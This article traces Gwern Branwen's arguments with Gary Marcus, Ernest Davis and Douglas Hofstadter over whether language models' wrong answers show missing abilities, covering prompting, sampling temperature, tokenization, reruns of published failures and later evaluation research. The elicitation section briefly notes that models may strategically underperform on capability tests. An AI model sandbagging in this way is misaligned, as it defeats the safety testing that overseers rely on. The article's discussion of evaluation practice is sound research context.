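# Gwern Branwen's replies to Gary Marcus, Douglas Hofstadter and other skeptics of language models

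## What did the skeptics claim, and how is a language model questioned?

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. To write, it predicts a piece, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and their prose was fluent enough to start an argument about whether the models understood any of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought they did not, and between 2020 and 2022 published wrong or absurd answers from the models as evidence. The independent writer Gwern Branwen, usually known as Gwern, disagreed. He reran failure cases with other prompts and settings, and argued that a failed answer cannot show that an ability is missing.

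### Putting a question to a base model

GPT-2 and the 2020 version of GPT-3 were base models, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or hold a conversation, as companies later trained chatbots to do. The user enters some text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. Marcus gave an example in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, his January 2020 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. He entered "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", and GPT-2 added "Greek" and then a sentence about having written Greek since elementary school.

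A language model continues a question as it would any other text. On the internet, where the training text came from, "How many eyes does a horse have?" might open a quiz, a children's story, a forum thread or a joke. "Two" is a reasonable continuation, but so is a punchline, or another question, because quizzes list questions in a row. Gwern advised anyone who got a knock-knock joke in reply to rewrite the prompt, since its few words had not established what kind of text it belonged to.

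The usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which includes a few worked examples of the task before the real question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples and compared the results with those from one example and from an instruction alone. The examples are only extra text in the prompt and don't change the model itself, but they do affect its score. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

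In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (July 2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker questioned GPT-3 using the prompt that OpenAI suggested for questions and answers. It contained five factual questions, on matters such as American life expectancy and the 1995 World Series, each followed by a correct one-sentence answer. Lacker then added his own questions. GPT-3 answered that a giraffe has two eyes, and it got four of five weight comparisons right, wrongly answering that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. When he asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it answered Queen Elizabeth I. Every example in the prompt paired a sensible question with a confident answer, and GPT-3 kept to that pattern. Lacker warned that its behavior "can change drastically with different prompts", and he pointed readers to prompts by Gwern and by Nick Cammarata that produced better answers in some of the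 cases where his had failed.

Besides writing the prompt, a user chooses settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model's next token is chosen. A token is a word or fragment of a word that the model reads and writes as one unit. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Sampling means choosing the next token at random according to those probabilities. At temperature T, the program first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that after "I speak fluent" a model gives "Greek" 60%, "English" 30% and "Italian" 10%. At temperature 1, it writes "Greek" 60% of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 78% of the time, and at 0 the program always takes the most probable token. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, his account of experiments he began in 2019, Gwern gives 0.7 as the customary value for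 GPT-2 prose but found 0.9 to 1 better for verse, because lower values produced too many repeated lines.

Such a value suits a poem better than a question with one right answer. An unlucky token early in a reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can spoil everything after it. Best-of ranking reduces that risk by generating several answers and keeping the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

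### Gwern and the scaling hypothesis

Gwern came to the dispute through generating poetry with language models. In February 2019 he retrained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on roughly three million lines of verse from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books. Later that year he and a collaborator, Shawn Presser, retrained the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. This kind of work is mostly reading samples and adjusting settings. He estimated that he read 50 to 100 poems from the full GPT-2 to find one worth keeping, and about five from GPT-3 once he had a good prompt.

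Branwen gained access to GPT-3 in June 2020 through a test interface. OpenAI (2020) described the interface as "text in, text out" and told users they could "program" it with a few examples. People had to apply for access, and many waited. Some of them instead used AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game running on a modified GPT-3.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern set out the view that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied at sufficient scale, so that larger networks trained on more data would become more intelligent. The dispute mattered to him because this view was false if GPT-3's wrong answers exposed a limit that size could not remove. If the answers came from poor prompts, the critics were overlooking some of the best evidence for it.

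### Marcus's case against GPT-2

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who founded two AI companies and wrote the book *Rebooting AI* with Davis. He is a nativist, meaning he thinks intelligence grows from inborn structure, such as the universal grammar proposed by the linguist Noam Chomsky or built-in ways of representing objects. The opposing tradition, empiricism, goes back to John Locke and holds that intelligence comes almost entirely from experience.

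Marcus saw GPT-2 as a chance to test Locke's side of the argument. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites and had built in no grammar, no categories such as noun and verb, and no prior notion of space, time or objects. He granted that nothing is a completely blank slate, since engineers still choose the network's basic design and learning procedure, but he thought GPT-2 came "awfully close". The neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2015 that programs encoding thoughts as sequences of numbers would acquire common sense. Marcus thought GPT-2 was a fair test of that idea too, since it represents sentences without Chomsky's tree structures.

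He called the system's fluency a major advance and said that in small batches its output was frequently indistinguishable from a native speaker's. It kept to a topic fairly well and to the characters in a passage very well, and it coped with typing errors. It sometimes answered ordinary factual questions, such as what it is called when the moon blocks the sun. Nearly all of this came from one algorithm and a large body of text, without hand-written rules.

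But Marcus said that GPT-2 had no idea what it was talking about, which he called a "dealbreaker". One of his prompts described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and stopped just before the total. GPT-2 continued with "five trophies". When he had posted such examples in October 2019, Facebook's chief AI scientist had attributed the errors to a quirk of numbers, so Marcus added prompts about people, places, causes and simple logic, and found GPT-2 just as unreliable. GPT-2's accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that he presented in December 2019.

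Some of Marcus's examples are weaker evidence than others. To see whether the Athens result would hold for places that appear less often in print, he tried five more and counted only one success, Figueres in Spain. "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent Creole" is a plain error. But he also counted as failures Cleveland and Trenton, which GPT-2 followed with "Spanish", and Hamburg, which it followed with "English". People from Cleveland seldom announce that they are fluent in English, and a second language is a natural way to finish that sentence. He also ran a prompt about the likely language of a man from Delphi three times, got Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic", and took the variation as a sign that the model lacked stable knowledge. Sampling would produce some variation even from a model that ranked Greek first, though three runs are too few to show how much of the variation was due to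 chance. The trophies example is better evidence because its prompt has only one sensible answer.

Marcus concluded more generally from these failures that prediction is not understanding. He was answering Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that people do predict words as they listen, and process the expected ones faster, but that they also understand sentences they could never have predicted. Shakespeare's audience was presumably surprised to hear a lover compared to a summer's day, but followed the thought anyway. Marcus described comprehension as interpretation, which means working out what has happened to which objects and keeping track of it over time. He thought that predicting that a number comes next was useful, but different from inferring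 what is on the table.

Marcus explained why so many people found GPT-2 impressive by comparing it to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that played a therapist mostly by matching keywords. If a user mentioned a wife, ELIZA asked about relationships, and people thought it understood them. In the Gradient essay, Marcus wrote that GPT-2 understood human relationships no more deeply than ELIZA had and merely drew on a larger database. He added that The Economist had discarded four weaker answers for each one it published in its "interview" with GPT-2. He concluded that Locke's hypothesis had so far failed despite being given every advantage, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

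Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* in effect replies to the main point, although he did not write it as a reply. It argues that sufficiently good prediction requires understanding, not that the two are the same. Gwern follows a model's error through training, measured in bits per character, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions still needed to identify the next letter. An untrained model needs 8. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers this to about 5, and learning spelling, word associations and grammar lowers it to around 2. He offers these figures as illustrations. People reach about 0.7. By the time a model nears that level, it has learned the easy regularities, but it still makes mistakes such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or losing track of whether a character is alive. He argues that removing those errors takes knowledge of causes, objects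 and people's intentions.

Gwern admitted that this argument had long struck him as a magic trick. The logic might be sound and still not apply to any real machine, because the necessary text might not exist, or the model might use all its capacity on surface detail. He had also suspected that the benefits of size were starting to diminish. He changed his mind after GPT-3, because its error fell about as far as expected from the trend in much smaller models.

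The two positions are closer to an empirical disagreement than they first appear. "Five trophies" is a failure to understand, but it is also a poor prediction, so alone it does not favor either man. Sutskever's remark was about perfect prediction, and GPT-2 was far from that. A better test is whether such errors decrease when the network grows and its design stays much the same. Within months of Marcus's essay, OpenAI had produced a model suited to this test. Brown and colleagues describe their method as a relatively straightforward scaling up of GPT-2's, with a larger model, more varied data and longer training.

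### Chronology

- January 2020: Marcus publishes "GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence".
- May 2020: OpenAI announces GPT-3. It has 175 billion parameters against GPT-2's 1.5 billion, or about 117 times as many.
- 11 June 2020: OpenAI opens its test interface to selected users. Gwern starts experimenting with GPT-3 that month.
- 6 July 2020: Lacker publishes his questions and answers.
- 18 July 2020: a commenter in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, passes on a reminder from Gwern to GPT-3 users, that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".
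- Summer 2020: in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, a user tries Marcus's GPT-2 examples on GPT-3 and notes that Gwern has already done so more thoroughly.
- 22 August 2020: Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, present new failures and write that "too little has changed" since GPT-2. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them.
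- 9 June 2022: The Economist publishes an article by Hofstadter, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, with GPT-3's answers to a set of nonsense questions. A LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, disputes his reading of them, and Gwern joins the discussion beneath it.

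## Does a wrong answer show that a model lacks an ability?

Gwern reminded readers that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. One successful prompt, with suitable settings, is enough to show that GPT-3 can do a task. Proving that it can't would require showing that every prompt fails, and nobody can try them all. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the number of possible full-length prompts has more than 9,600 digits. For Gwern the question was therefore "whether any prompt works", which a critic could not answer by showing that one prompt had failed.

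Branwen compared the critics' tests to an IQ test of a child who dislikes the examiner. The child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly do well by accident, so a low score is weak evidence of low ability. He also cited the blogger Scott Alexander's point that a few percent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey, including that lizard people rule the earth or that they have had a fatal heart attack. Nobody concludes that these people cannot think. Both comparisons are good reasons to test GPT-3 again before reaching a verdict, but they don't show that it can think. We have plenty of other evidence that children and survey-takers can think, but whether GPT-3 could was still in dispute.

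### Four common causes of error

Gwern traced most of GPT-3's errors to short context, bad prompts, tokenization and random sampling. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so in a long exchange it eventually continued the text without the opening facts or examples.

A prompt can affect the quality of a reply as well as its subject, because a model also imitates bad writing. Arram Sabeti illustrated this in a July 2020 blog post, *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. He gave GPT-3 the title and author of an invented story under four different introductions and published the first five stories from each. The stories that followed "Here is an award winning short story" were better written than those supposedly from fanfiction.net, which also had more spelling mistakes. Sabeti was the only judge, so this is only an illustration. The effect of prompts has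 been measured on Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored below chance with OpenAI's own prompt and above 70% with better prompts.

Tokenization, the division of text into tokens, hides spelling from the model. GPT-3 receives a code number for each token, not the letters in it. A number such as 70710 may be one token or several, so the digits that a person would line up in columns have no fixed place. Matt Brockman, an early user, tested thousands of sums and found that GPT-3 was several times as accurate when he put commas in the numbers. Gwern found that it also solved anagrams better with spaces between the letters, because each letter then had its own token.

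Gwern wanted people to rule out other causes of a failure before considering explanations like "language models will never solve X". He advised them to check the prompt for ambiguity, choose settings that suit the task, try several approaches, and read the wrong answers closely to see where they go wrong. He also recommended looking at the probability of each token, which can show that the right answer came a close second. Some problems need more steps than the model can carry out while producing one token, so he suggested having it write out its working.

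### How temperature 0 can miss the likelier answer

Temperature 0 looks like the fairest setting for a factual question, because it removes chance. But taking the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose that an answer can begin with A, which has probability 0.6, or with B, which has 0.4. After A, the best continuation has a probability of only 0.3. After B, it has 0.9. The probabilities of the two complete answers are:

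- A answer: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- B answer: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

At temperature 0, the program takes A and cannot go back, so it always gives the A answer, even though the B answer is twice as likely. A tester who repeated the question a hundred times might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the model had no other answer. At temperature 1, the B answer comes up 36% of the time. Best-of ranking over 20 samples misses it only if it appears in none of them, and the probability of that is 0.64²⁰, or about 1 in 7,500.

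So if B is correct, the same model is always wrong at temperature 0 and almost always right with ranking. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* wrote that this had happened with some of the errors in circulation. It may also have happened in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, where Marcus and Davis ran all 157 of their tests at temperature 0, although they repeated 148 of them at 0.7.

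The most probable answer, which ranking selects, may be wrong. If A were correct in the example, temperature 0 would look better than ranking. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that using ranking means testing a different algorithm. That is correct, and a good reason to publish the settings with every result. But temperature 0 is also a choice of algorithm, so it is not a neutral option either.

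### What does a right answer show?

Gwern's claim that a success proves an ability needs more qualification than his claim about failures. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and casual users of GPT-3 often kept trying until they liked the result. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* opens with this worry, and adds that people trim the text and share only their interesting transcripts. The commenter who had warned about temperature 0 replied that bad prompting does far more damage, because it can turn a near-certain success into one in billions, while selection can make a 1-in-100 success look typical. The commenter may well be right about the size of the two effects, but that does not make a hand-picked success more trustworthy.

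A prompt can also give the answer away, either through its examples or because someone keeps rewording it until the right answer appears. Testers can address both problems by settling the prompt and settings before asking new questions, then comparing all the results with the score expected from guessing.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who ran a Tumblr chatbot on a series of language models, had doubts that this remedy does not resolve. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) agreed with Gwern that prompting greatly underestimates models' knowledge, because predicting a text includes predicting its author's mistakes, but argued that successes are also hard to interpret. A person who refines a prompt draws on their own knowledge of the language and the task, so the test measures the person and the machine together. And when a larger model scores higher, it may have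 become better at the task or only better at inferring which task the prompt's author intended.

For example, nostalgebraist pointed out that on most benchmarks, GPT-3 with few-shot prompts did about as well as BERT-Large, a model roughly 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 knew far more than the prompts revealed, or its extra size had achieved little, and more prompting could not settle which. nostalgebraist preferred tests that train the model on the task, which leaves no doubt about what it should do, much as an experimenter puts food at the end of a maze to find out whether a mouse can solve it. In a note added in November 2021, nostalgebraist mentioned that researchers had by then used such training to make GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size.

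A model may also have an ability but use it unreliably. A student who gets half of a mathematics test right has usually learned about half the material. As nostalgebraist observed, a language model with the same score may be able to do every problem but fail at random, or fail when the question says "solve for X" and succeed when it says "find X". The researcher known as janus replied with test results from GPT-3, which sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time after a plain description of the task, 50% after ten examples, and 76% after a prompt written like Python documentation, with no examples. The Python-style prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so the plain description must have failed to bring out something that GPT-3 already had. The two disagreed about what that was. nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 was blending memorized programming tutorials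 and had nothing like a general sorting procedure, and took its sensitivity to wording as evidence.

Gwern's claim does not settle this, because he did not define knowledge. One LessWrong user asked what to say about a model that explains gravity in Einstein's terms 10% of the time and in Newton's 20%, and whose answers are off topic the other 70%. A model that beats chance on new questions must contain some of the relevant information, but it may still be useless to a person who needs a correct answer on the first try.

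### Parity and rhyme

Failures are evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though a defender can blame any of them on the prompt and no number of them can rule out that some prompt would work. If one sensible prompt in five would bring out the ability, twenty independent prompts would all fail only about 1% of the time. Someone who has tried twenty without success therefore has good reason to think that the ability is either missing or hard to reach. Gwern reasoned in much the same way, and more than once concluded that GPT-3 lacked an ability.

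In one case, Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. GPT-3's probabilities for the two answers stayed almost exactly at 50:50 however many examples he added. This is much better evidence of a missing ability than a wrong answer is, because he read the probabilities directly, so sampling could not have hidden anything. But it covers only prompts that require an immediate answer. Another user objected that GPT-3 could follow the parity algorithm almost perfectly and was just a little prone to mistakes.

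Gwern made a bolder prediction about rhyme: no prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, and greater scale would bring "only minor improvements". GPT-3 rhymed less well than its other writing would suggest, and he blamed tokenization. Two words that sound alike may have no token in common, so the model has to learn each rhyme from seeing the words used together. He had tried phonetic spelling and spaced-out letters without a breakthrough, and many other users had failed too. Some of them were trying to prove him wrong, so their failures are more informative than a skeptic's would be.

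In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write long stretches of flawless rhyming couplets. Gwern was surprised, but after testing it he decided that it had not learned how words sound. It failed to explain simple puns, and it was hard to get it to write a poem that didn't rhyme. He thought it had memorized more rhyming pairs than he had expected, and that training on human ratings had taught it to use only those pairs. He also suspected that it chose its rhymes in advance, since nothing could rhyme so well if it only looked for a word at the end of the line.

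*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. They looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognizable concepts. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the next line. At the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the new line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either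 because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some.

This supports Gwern's guess about planning, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model knows sounds, because the inserted words often did not rhyme and the model still wrote toward them. Hanna and Ameisen ran a more useful test of his prediction about scale in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They gave 985 opening lines to Qwen-3 models of different sizes. The smallest models usually failed to rhyme, while the one with 14 billion parameters produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel. The researchers used the most probable token at each step, so by Gwern's argument the true ability may be higher. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise reports that signs of the coming rhyme at the line break are stronger in larger models. The improvement with scale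 is more than minor, even though these models still read tokens.

Gwern's diagnosis has held up better than his forecast. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to judge from a model's internal activity whether two words rhyme. They used 200 rhyming pairs with different spellings, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that did not rhyme. For the smallest GPT-2, the classifier was right at most 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting slashes between the letters, which forces the model to read them one by one, raised this to 79%. Tokenization had weakened the information about sound without erasing it. The slashes did not necessarily improve models' answers when Liao and Shi asked them about rhymes, which fits Gwern's failure with spaced-out letters in 2020. Further training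 on phonetic spelling did help, and Gwern had suggested something close to that.

None of this rules out Gwern's explanation that the models have memorized many rhyming pairs. In the Qwen-3 test the model chose its own rhyming word, but Gwern wanted tests with words that the examiner picks or invents. *P-CoT* (2025), a study of prompting for pronunciation tasks, cites earlier work in which text-based models still did much worse than people when asked directly about sounds.

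### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a similar argument broke out over reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they tested such models on puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Past a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt included the method of solution. Marcus wrote about the result in his newsletter under the title *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*

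Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a coauthor. He blamed the tests for the models' failures. Solving the puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, more than the models had room to write. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves, the models wrote a correct one. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, because under the rules six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Lawsen later said he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the point about the impossible puzzles is sound.

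These objections explain only some of the failures. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which fit easily within the limit, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake around move 100. The models also failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But a model can know the method for ten disks and still almost never finish. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete all 1,023 correctly about once in 29,000 attempts. Apple's tests are good evidence that these models could not reliably carry out long procedures by hand, but weak evidence that they did not know the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi.

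### Elicitation in current evaluation

Elicitation means finding the prompt and settings under which a model shows what it can do. It has become a practical concern for companies that test their models for dangerous abilities before release. A poor prompt in 2020 led at worst to an unfair article about GPT-3, but in a safety test it can lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, including better prompts, further training and more computation.

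*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since outsiders with better tools or more computing power may get more out of it. It recommends that developers publish the test conditions along with the score. It also warns that models can underperform strategically on tests. Gwern's comparison of GPT-3 to a child who fails on purpose was only an analogy, but evaluators now have to consider whether models literally do this.

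The same reasoning appears in academic research. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about one testing configuration if it omits how the researchers elicited those abilities. It cites work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation method made much more difference on some tasks than changing the model version.

Not all current evaluators accept Gwern's view of what a success shows. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) agrees with him that one wrong answer does not show that a model lacks an ability, since the cause may be unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the answer. But it defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions, and by that standard one correct answer proves no more than one wrong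 answer.

There is also no agreed point at which testers have tried hard enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort is enough. Testers can still report that an ability did not appear after a stated amount of effort, and other people can check that by trying harder.

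## What happened when the published failure cases were tried again, and who was persuaded?

### Marcus's GPT-2 examples on GPT-3

In the summer of 2020, Gwern and a LessWrong user each tested GPT-3 on the examples from Marcus's GPT-2 essay, and the user reported that their results agreed. The user's short transcript is in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*.

The user turned Marcus's unfinished sentences into questions for the physicist Stephen Hawking. The prompt described Hawking as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. Writing as Hawking, GPT-3 answered that two plates with one cookie each hold two cookies, but that three such plates hold eight. It then wrote the user's next line too, objecting and giving the correct total, and had Hawking agree. It got the next total right, for three plates with two cookies each. It also answered that an anvil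 would crush your foot, that a bottle of hydrochloric acid would kill you, and that A must be bigger than C when A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. The user regenerated one reply because the program had frozen.

The user concluded from five right answers out of six that Marcus was wrong and that GPT-3 had some common sense and some ability to reason, though less than an adult. The user even took GPT-3's wrong answer of eight cookies as a good sign, because it then corrected itself. The correction suggests that GPT-3 could produce the right total, but anyone who relied on its first answer would have been wrong.

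Another participant in the thread was more easily persuaded. They gave GPT-3 a line in which a father explains that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg, and GPT-3 added joke definitions of the two words that roughly fitted the rule. Several further tries produced nonsense, and the participant concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but thought it was supposed to imitate a dumb human. The one good reply could equally well have been luck.

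Gwern also tried examples from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), in which the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They rely mainly on thought experiments, so better answers from GPT-3 challenge their argument less directly than they challenge Marcus's.

The LessWrong user had changed both the model and the prompt, so the transcript can't show which change made the difference. In *My Bet*, published in June 2022, Scott Alexander changed only the model. He took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and entered them word for word into the latest version of GPT-3. It got five clearly right: the trophies, the cookies, the acid, and the languages of people from Mykonos and Hamburg. Two answers were debatable. GPT-3 wrote that a foot hit by an anvil would tend to bleed, and it continued the sentence about growing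 up in Trenton with "Spanish". It got the other two wrong, writing that keys left in a pub were in the speaker's purse and that a broken bottle that had lost all its water was still a third full. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data, and found no sign that it had.

Alexander then kept the same model and changed the wording. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, GPT-3 answered English. His first rewording of the keys prompt got the answer that they would be "gone" by the next morning, which is plausible for keys left in a bar. When he labeled the lines as a question and an answer, GPT-3 responded that the keys were on the table in the bar. The newer model fixed five of the nine failures, and clearer wording fixed two more. He did not reword the other two.

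Alexander attributed the improvement to size, but unlike GPT-2, the newer model had further training on examples labeled by hired workers, which OpenAI used to make it follow instructions. His results are good evidence that Marcus's examples did not show a permanent limit of language models, but weaker evidence that size alone explains the improvement.

### The 157 tests behind "GPT-3, Bloviator"

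Marcus and Davis wanted to test GPT-3 themselves. Marcus later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had promised them an invitation with special priority in 2020 but never followed up. OpenAI didn't open GPT-3 to everyone until November 2021. In the meantime, Marcus and Davis tried out questions on the game AI Dungeon and discarded any that it answered reasonably. Douglas Summers-Stay ran the rest on GPT-3 itself.

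The 157 tests used only about 80 prompts, because Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once at temperature 0 and once at his preferred settings, which included a temperature of 0.7. Marcus and Davis judged 71 of the answers successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed.

Gwern objected that GPT-3 had solved about half of a set of questions that Marcus and Davis had selected for failure. Marcus and Davis had openly said that they designed the questions to be hard for current systems, that the set was not a representative sample, and that the totals were "essentially meaningless". The two positions are compatible. GPT-3 would presumably have scored higher on the unscreened questions, but nobody can say how much higher, because Marcus and Davis kept no record of the ones they discarded. Their article did not depend on the totals, though. They argued that GPT-3 was not a reliable interpreter of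 the world, and failures on easy questions support that regardless of how they found them.

AI Dungeon was a poor screening tool in other ways. According to an August 2020 note in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, the first reply in the game's custom mode came from GPT-2. Marcus and Davis did not record which mode they used, so they may have screened some questions with the wrong model. They also wrote many of their prompts in the second person because that suits AI Dungeon, so GPT-3 often received text that read like a scene from an adventure game.

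This may have affected the best-known example. In the prompt, "you" pour a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis commented that GPT-3 seemed to think grape juice was a poison. A text adventure might well end a scene that way, and a story that dwells on an unnoticed ingredient leads the reader to expect harm.

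But the same list contains three versions with a more dangerous ingredient: bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in the hospital in all three, and Marcus and Davis counted these answers as successes. If GPT-3 was only following the pattern of the story, that excuses its answer about grape juice, but then the other three answers don't show any knowledge of poisons. Comparing prompts that differ in one word is more informative than any of the four answers alone, and here the comparison supports the critics.

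Marcus and Davis expected defenders to reword their questions, and tried it themselves. They told GPT-3 that some actions have serious consequences and others are safe, then asked it to choose between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, and it correctly chose the safe one. They argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a serious problem for a user who doesn't already know the answer. One correct choice between two options could also be a lucky guess.

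### Alexander's rerun and Marcus's reply

In the same essay, Alexander ran six of the failed prompts from the "Bloviator" article on the newer GPT-3, again without changing a word. He counted four clear successes. In one, the drinker now takes a sip to find out whether grape juice spoils the taste, and in another, someone removes the legs of a dining table to get it through a doorway that was too narrow. He gave half a point for a fifth answer and none for the sixth, about buying Jack a toy top, where GPT-3 wrote that Jack would "like a bottom".

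One of the four successes was a prompt about clothes left at a dry cleaner. The speaker dropped them off yesterday, has not yet picked them up, and asks where they are. In 2020 GPT-3 had continued, "I have a lot of clothes." When one reader of the article labeled the lines as a question and an answer, GPT-3 replied that the clothes were in the dryer. The labels got it to attempt the question, but its answer was still wrong. The new model answered the original prompt correctly.

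The half point was for a prompt about a defense lawyer who is due in court and finds a stain on his suit pants, but has a clean, stylish and expensive bathing suit. In 2020 GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit, and a bailiff showed him into the courtroom. The 2022 version also had him wear it, but added that this would not normally be appropriate and that he could explain himself to the court. Alexander thought this version had followed the story's obvious direction while recognizing that the idea was bad. He took off half a point because the answer suggested that the court might be lenient. Marcus cited the same answer as one of his examples that still held up.

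The two men were grading different tasks. The answer is fine as a continuation of a comic story, because a writer who mentions the couture and Isabel probably means the lawyer to wear the bathing suit to court. It would be terrible advice to a real lawyer. The prompt does not specify whether the model should continue a story or give advice. But the 2022 answer does show that the model had information about what people wear in court, which the earlier answer left open.

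Alexander argued that each failure Marcus published had disappeared in the next model or two, so the failures could not be evidence of whatever language models lacked. He did not claim that this refuted Marcus. If people still used ELIZA, he wrote, he might complain that it greets you again whenever you type "Hello" mid-conversation. Its makers could fix that within a year without making ELIZA intelligent.

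Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that a correct answer to any given example had become more likely, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He attributed this to more data about how people use words, and saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the models still had no internal picture of the physical and social world, so anyone who tried could still break them. He judged them by whether the same kinds of failure kept appearing, not by whether a particular prompt failed again.

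Researchers had recently found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised GPT-3's scores on some reasoning problems. Marcus asked Davis to look into it, and Davis got a new failure on his first try. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that someone must first bury the cow, that a new one takes nine months to be born, and that the cow would therefore be alive again in nine months. Davis later posted more runs in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), where some of the answers to the cow prompts are correct or acceptable. He called the collection somewhat cherry-picked for failure and said he had left out about ten correct answers to another story.

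Marcus also offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. This would have fairly tested whether GPT-4 was free of such errors. It would have been a poor test of whether the model understood anything, because two experienced people can try hundreds of questions in a day and would find plenty of failures even if it answered 95% of them correctly.

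### The status report of June 2022

Davis and Marcus also reran their whole set, which was a better response to Alexander than a few more examples. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they gave 80 prompts to text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 then generally available, at a temperature of 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, which they called a slight improvement. They agreed that the new version gave far fewer bizarre answers, stayed on topic better and varied less between runs.

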